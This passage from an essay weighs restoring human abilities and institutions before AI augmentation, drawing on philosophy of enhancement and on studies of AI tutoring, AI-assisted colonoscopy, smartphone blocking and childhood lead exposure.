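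The warning about dictatorship is useful, because a badly designed halt could produce one. But Schmachtenberger asks for too much before anyone can proceed. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rival countries and chemical companies phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer without first restructuring capitalism. AI is a harder case, because those gases had substitutes and gave nobody a military advantage. Still, people can sometimes remove the worst effects of competition while continuing to compete.

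### Treatment, enhancement and what counts as normal

Putting repair first resembles a familiar priority in medicine. *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (Daniels, 2000) discusses the line between care that prevents, cures or eases a disease or disability and interventions that improve a normal function. Daniels thinks society has a special duty to provide the first kind because illness takes away opportunities that a person would otherwise have had.

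The philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes medicine from enhancement for a different reason. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argues that medicine aims at health, which is a limited goal, whereas enhancement expresses a wish to master nature. He fears that people who design their own abilities, or their children's, will stop seeing talent as partly luck and feel less obligation to people with less talent. His reasoning would count against enhancement even after human conditions had been restored, so Daniels offers better support for a claim about what to do first.

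The line between treatment and enhancement can be hard to draw. In a well-known example, two boys will grow to about 160 cm without growth hormone, one because a tumour damaged his ability to make it and the other because his parents are short. Giving the hormone to the first boy is treatment and to the second is enhancement, although both would benefit equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* adds that the same operation can be either. Surgery to strengthen an ankle treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one who wants to win races. The distinction still makes sense in such cases, but philosophers disagree about how much it matters morally.

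The distinction between restoration and enhancement is harder to apply to attention, education and institutions. Doctors can say what a healthy lung does because human lungs work in much the same way everywhere, but there is no such natural standard for universities. Reading is even harder to classify, since most people in history could not read. Compared with what is normal for the species, mass literacy is an enormous enhancement, so a government that restores reading skills is restoring an earlier generation's enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people in these debates usually reserve the word "enhancement" for biomedical methods, though other ways of improving abilities also raise ethical questions.

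So "restoration" has to mean bringing people back to a level that they or their parents once had, or up to a level they need for some purpose, rather than simply a return to nature.

### The reversal test

Why should anyone stop there? tsvibt took his reversal test from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). In their version, someone who thinks that neither more nor less intelligence would be better must give a reason to believe that the present level is about the best possible. LessWrong's *reversal test* gives lifespan as another example and quotes Bostrom and Ord's concession that preferring the present state is sometimes justified.

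They also tell a story about a poison that enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. People accept a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they were before the poison unless they prevent it. Few people would want to prevent it. If fear of change were the real objection to greater intelligence, it would now count against interfering. The therapy only restored people's intelligence while the poison lasted, but it becomes an enhancement as the poison disappears, even though the therapy itself hasn't changed.

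The restoration view does fairly well on the simple test, because its supporters don't think present levels of concentration and judgment are best and want to raise them. They would have trouble with the test only if they wanted to restore attention to its level in, say, 2005 and forbid any improvement beyond that. Putting restoration first doesn't require such a limit.

The test is also less decisive when the effects of two things depend on each other. More power may be harmful at today's level of judgement but helpful at a higher one, so asking about power alone is misleading. Clarke (2016) argues on other grounds that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. But supporters of repair should still answer the reversed question of whether people would be better off with less power until the repairs are done. Hartzog and Silbey in effect say yes about facial recognition,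 and the columnist says yes about short videos.

### Whether there was a better condition to restore

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, says that Hartzog and Silbey seem to judge AI's effects against how courts, universities and newspapers should work rather than how they do. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract in which he says this.

Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, thinks the decline began well before AI. In 2020, reporters at The New York Times protested against James Bennet, who ran the separate opinion pages, and he lost his job. Horwitz thinks a healthy newspaper would have told the reporters to mind their own business. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. If he is right, removing AI would not stop the decline, which is a point in favour of direct repair.

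Some of the evidence shows that things used to be better. In the US government's long-running tests, 13-year-olds scored seven points lower in reading in 2023 than in 2012, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center surveys show that in 1964 about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time, compared with about a fifth in 2024.

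But in 1964 officials in the South still kept many Black citizens from voting. In that respect, the government Americans trusted so much was far worse than today's. Trust is worth restoring only where an institution deserves it, so a reformer who wanted to restore that trust would have to make government more reliable, not just more popular.

It is therefore better to restore particular conditions than a whole period. We can aim for children to read as well as children did in 2012, and for courts to hear cases promptly, without claiming that any past society was in good order. Schmachtenberger would go further, since he thinks civilisation has been misaligned for most of its history and needs a design it has never had. Building such a design is much riskier than restoring earlier conditions, because nobody has seen it work.

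### Who would define a good condition

People who want repair have incompatible ideas of a healthy person or institution. Hartzog and Silbey value hierarchy, defined roles and accountability. Tivy tells people to escape the moral rules that contain them. Horwitz sees the protest at The New York Times as a loss of discipline, while the reporters presumably saw it as holding an editor to account.

Whoever defines the damage gains power. A government that regulates social media feeds as if they were drugs would decide which uses of people's attention are unhealthy, and it might first restrict the uses that embarrass it. The danger is smaller if the rules cover design, such as endless feeds, rather than what people post. Elected bodies and courts can review such rules, but only if they function properly.

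People with very different values can agree on some of the conditions to restore. A monk, a trade unionist and a software engineer all need to be able to read a long document, check a claim and get a fair hearing in court. Restoring conditions like these should come first because it leaves people free to disagree about the rest.

### Whether AI could help with the repair

Perlman thinks critics should examine when AI might reduce institutions' existing faults. Horwitz reports that one of Perlman's examples is people who cannot get a lawyer. Their choice is often between imperfect AI advice and none.

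Suppose people win 20% of some type of case without help, 35% with AI and 60% with a lawyer. If 70 out of 100 people have no lawyer or AI and the other 30 have lawyers, the whole group wins 32 cases. If all 100 switch to AI, they win 35. But if 50 had lawyers to begin with, the switch reduces the number of wins from 40 to 35. These made-up figures show why Perlman's question about the comparison matters. AI helps most if it reaches the people without lawyers and isn't used as an excuse to stop paying for lawyers for everyone else.

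Hartzog and Silbey quote a proposal for using AI safely in public offices. A named person would remain accountable, staff could check that the system was working, and offices would not use AI for work where it weakened public legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey think organisations under pressure to save money will not keep to such rules. They also cite an Alaskan school policy on mobile phones that referred to studies an AI had made up, which officials had not checked carefully enough.

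Some tools are more promising. The post on metacrisis and AI governance mentions Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. In one, people voted on short statements about how to regulate Uber, and software grouped the voters by their answers so that organisers could find proposals with support in every group. This strengthened public discussion without replacing it, and required nothing close to a frontier model. Tutoring and legal advice may gain more from stronger models, but most of these repairs could begin with existing ones, so the hope that AI will help is a weak reason to race to build more powerful systems.

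### Repair with and without a pause

Taken literally, "repair first" means that someone has to delay augmentation. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will leave at 18 in 2040, when superintelligence arrives even under Plan A. Anyone who wants a better-educated generation before superintelligence therefore needs a halt of at least 13 years. Bostrom's objection about the people who would die during a delay applies to that halt too.

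Few of the writers here ask for AI development to wait until human conditions are restored. Most want governments to put more effort into repair while development continues. This can help where repairs are quick. A school can ban phones within a term, and a legislature can prohibit facial recognition in one session. But training judges or rebuilding a regulator takes years, so without a slowdown these institutions could fall further behind with each new model.

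The view also gives a pause a purpose, which is to restore human conditions. If people use the time only to study models, they may restart development with better alignment methods but the same governments, companies and voters. The people who control an aligned superintelligence will still need good judgement, and everyone else will need institutions strong enough to restrain them.

A pause in training would not by itself fix social media feeds, weak schools or the careless use of chatbots. It could even lead politicians to think they had dealt with these problems. A pause also depends on some of the institutions that need repair, since governments have to write the limits, inspect data centres and avoid abusing their powers.

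This last difficulty is less serious than it looks, because a pause needs only a few competent agencies, whereas general repair involves thousands of schools, courts and local offices. Governments could start with the agencies that would oversee AI, then use whatever time a pause gives them for the slower repairs. They would need to state in advance which repairs must be finished before development resumes, because a pause that waited for a fully repaired society would never end.

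## Experiments on AI use, attention and lost ability

The argument for restoring human conditions before augmenting anyone depends on two factual claims, that using AI weakens people's own abilities and that repairing ordinary conditions, such as concentration or children's health, would bring large gains. Researchers have tested parts of both.

### Students who practised with AI

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic and the students then practised on their own. They then took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

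Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had laptops with GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but the researchers told the program to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers also supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

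| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower in the exam than those who never had AI. The true loss could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no clear difference to exam scores. The 2025 journal version has a fairer title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

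Many of the students were probably copying answers from GPT Base. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" On problems that GPT Base always got right, it raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did, but there was no sign of a benefit in the exam. GPT Base's mistakes are a less likely explanation for the exam results. It answered correctly only about half the time, but students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it had often reasoned wrongly. Better models make fewer mistakes, which would make copying more tempting.

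Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The programmers in METR's first study similarly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. A school therefore cannot find out by asking students whether a tool is teaching them anything.

This trial shows that students learned less, not that they lost an ability they already had. The exam also came straight after practice, so it is weak evidence of what they would remember a month later. A 2026 experiment involving one of the same researchers did include a delayed test. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues report that students with an AI tutor worked more slowly and tried fewer questions but got more of them right. After a mistake, they needed fewer attempts to get back to a correct answer, though they spent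 more time on each question where the tutor helped. Results on the delayed test were most encouraging when the tutor was part of a program that had students master one kind of problem before moving on, but even those gains were only marginally significant and mostly involved material the students had practised.

### Doctors before and after AI arrived

Testing whether AI erodes a skill requires people who already have that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

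The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This is much weaker evidence of cause than the Turkish trial, even though the fall is striking. The Turkish school had placed students in ordinary classes at random, so before the trial the groups of classes differed only by chance. The researchers also tested all the groups during the same weeks. Some groups had laptops and others didn't, but the GPT Tutor classes had them and did about as well in the exam as the classes without laptops.

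In Poland, all the doctors started using AI at about the same time, and the researchers had no similar group who carried on without it. Anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas.

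Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had dropped by 31%. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and there was no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, almost 40%, had the largest drop, and unusually high rates are often followed by more typical ones.

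But the rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. I think a real decline in performance is quite likely to be part of the explanation, though its size is very uncertain.

The decline may also be less serious than it sounds. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight instead of six), so they may mainly have missed smaller growths, but the numbers are too small to confirm this.

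Doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and concentrated less without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If the problem is a habit of attention, it might disappear soon after a doctor stops using AI, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

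The study also suggests a flaw in the usual way of testing AI. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% of those without it, an apparent gain of almost three points. Before AI was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%, although the comparison with those earlier months has the weaknesses already described. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. A hospital group could avoid this problem by introducing AI first at randomly chosen centres and comparing their doctors' unaided work with that of doctors still waiting for it.

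Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. The effect would matter most where a person has to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, a doctor who could correct 50 of an AI's errors would correct only 40 if that ability fell by a fifth.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

The Abu Dhabi columnist who compared AI to a moving walkway wanted people to recover their concentration before relying on AI. A trial in the United States and Canada offers some evidence that they could. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer.

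Half the participants began at once, and the other half waited two weeks as a comparison group. The researchers measured attention with a five-minute test in which people press a key when they see a city but not when they see a mountain. The table shows the results for those who began at once.

| Measure | Before | After two weeks of blocking | Two weeks after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily phone use | 314 minutes | 161 minutes | 265 minutes |
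| Wellbeing, out of 7 | 4.65 | 5.05 | 4.89 |
| Mental health, out of 7 | 4.58 | 5.22 | 5.08 |
| Attention score | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

The people waiting for their block did not change until it began, and then they improved by similar amounts. Practice at the test therefore probably doesn't explain the gain in attention, which Castelo and colleagues compare to being ten years younger. Wellbeing and mental health were still clearly better two weeks after the block ended. About 60% of the gain in attention also remained, but this is small enough to be due to chance.

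Most of the volunteers found the block too hard. Only 266 set it up, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main results include people who broke the rules, provided they completed all the surveys. Attention improved only slightly more among those who obeyed than in the whole group, so cutting down may work nearly as well as stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports a similar result from a German trial. People who used their phones for an hour less each day for a week had larger and steadier benefits four months later than people who gave them up completely for that week.

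Expectations may account for some of the improvement. The volunteers knew that the study was about phones and wellbeing, and 83% were keen to use their phones less. Castelo and colleagues note that the effect on depression was larger than the average for antidepressants, but drug trials normally compare a drug with a placebo, and this study had no placebo. The attention test is less susceptible to expectations, although someone who expects to do better may try harder.

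The columnist blames short videos and defends chatbots, but the trial does not show which part of the internet was responsible, because it blocked both on people's phones. The trial does suggest that willpower is a poor way to restore attention, since most of the volunteers wanted to cut down and three-quarters still failed to keep to the plan. Changing how feeds work, or banning phones in schools, would require less willpower from each person.

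### Lead exposure compared with embryo selection

Lead damages children's developing brains, and for decades cars released it into the air by burning leaded petrol. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol and other sources, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points each. The estimates used blood tests from national surveys that began in 1976, with earlier lead levels inferred from petrol sales.

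*Childhood lead exposure in France* converts blood lead into IQ points using an analysis that combined studies of children in several countries. A child loses 3.9 points as blood lead rises from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, another 1.9 between 10 and 20, and 1.1 between 20 and 30. These figures are consistent with a gain of about 1.9 IQ points each time a child's blood lead is halved. Lowering it from 5 to 2.5 therefore gains as much as lowering it from 20 to 10, so a clean-up that stops halfway misses much of the benefit.

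The table compares these gains with the estimates for embryo selection by Karavani and colleagues and in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The blood lead figures use the halving rule.

| Change | Estimated gain per child |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best-scoring embryo with 2019 methods | About 2.5 IQ points |
| Choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score | At most about 6 |
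| Blood lead of 2.5 instead of 5 | 1.9 |
| Blood lead of 2.5 instead of 10 | 3.8 |
| Blood lead of 2.5 instead of 20 | 5.7 |

Preventing lead poisoning would help a badly exposed child about as much as embryo selection could at best, and it doesn't require IVF. It could also reach far more children. McFarland and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 800 million children worldwide are exposed to high levels of lead. Embryo selection that gave a million future children 2.5 points each would add 2.5 million points in total, while cleaner surroundings that gave 100 million children 1.9 points each would add 190 million.

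The gain would be much smaller in rich countries that have already dealt with most of the problem. Only about 1% of American children born between 2011 and 2015 had blood lead above 5. According to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, the main routes of exposure that caused the 824 million lost IQ points are now largely closed. The World Bank's *A World Without Lead* estimates that 765 million IQ points were lost worldwide in 2019, 95% of them in low- and middle-income countries, so most of the remaining gain is there. It identifies the recycling of lead-acid batteries, such as car batteries, as the largest source of pollution today.

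These estimates come from observing children, because randomly exposing them to lead would be unethical. Children with more lead in their blood often come from poorer families, and researchers may not have fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children*, a 2004 review, found that lead explained only 1–4% of the variation in children's cognitive ability, and that social status and the quality of care mattered far more.

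That doesn't contradict the estimates of IQ points lost. If lead lowered every child's IQ by five points, it would explain none of the differences between them, yet removing it would raise them all by five points. But the review is a good reason for rich countries to look beyond lead to poverty and poor care, which are harder to fix. *Foretelling the Future* points out a different weakness in the evidence for embryo selection, which comes mostly from models rather than from following the children who are born.

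Lead poisoning is an awkward example for anyone who wants to restore adults' lost abilities, because the World Bank describes some of its effects as irreversible. Cleaning up lead protects future children but doesn't help someone poisoned in 1968. It also takes as long as embryo selection to produce more capable adults.

### From better scores to better government

None of these studies measured whether people became better at judging risks, choosing leaders or supervising AI. Someone who concentrates well can still pursue a bad plan, and people make most large decisions about AI through companies, agencies and elections.

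Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 51% chance of being right. If they err independently, the majority is right about 58% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 55% raises the majority's to about 84%, so a small improvement in individuals can greatly improve a group. But if they all take their opinion from the same source, the majority is right only 55% of the time. Trials of individuals therefore cannot measure whether restored abilities lead to better government, because that also depends on institutions.

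The fall in American lead exposure cannot yet serve as a test on a whole society. McFarland and colleagues project that the average loss from lead will shrink from 2.6 IQ points in 2015 to about 2 in 2030, as the most exposed generations die. But Americans born since 2001, who largely escaped harmful exposure, are 25 at most and hold few senior positions. Even when they hold more, it will be hard to separate the effect of less lead from everything else that has changed since their grandparents' time.

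A more direct experiment would give teams of officials the same set of AI safety reports, some with serious flaws planted in them. Half the teams, chosen at random, would first spend several weeks with fewer interruptions and better training. If those teams caught more of the flaws, that would be some evidence that restoration helps people govern AI, though it would fall far short of showing that a whole country had become wiser.

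### How much depends on the design of the tool

GPT Base and GPT Tutor both used GPT-4, so the difference between them had nothing to do with how fast AI was advancing. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop at that model. Even if every company had complied, the Turkish school could still have given its students either program, with the same results.

Other evidence also suggests that, for everyday skills, the design of a tool can matter at least as much as the pace of development. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT in their effect on learning, although GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor at reasoning tests. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) concludes that an AI mentor can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it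 refuses to do the work for them and asks them to reflect on their methods.

Better-designed AI tutors will not necessarily outsell the others. Students could not tell that GPT Base had left them worse prepared, so they have little reason to prefer a program that makes them work harder. The safeguards also depended on a teacher and another member of staff staying in each room to stop students opening other websites, and nobody does that when students are doing homework. A school that buys a tutor with safeguards may need to set more of its graded work in class.

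It is less clear what a better design would be for doctors, and Mori says there is no established remedy yet. Occasional days without AI may not be enough, since the Polish doctors already did nearly half their examinations without it and their detection rate still fell. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing systems that explain their reasons or force the user to think before accepting an answer. For example, an AI might mark a growth only after the doctor has had a few seconds to spot it.

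The pace of development still affects how well people can do this work. Teachers had to prepare solutions and lists of mistakes for GPT Tutor's practice problems. Each time a company replaced the underlying model, someone would need to check that the tutor's hints still worked. If companies release new models every few months, a school may be using a version that nobody has tested on students.
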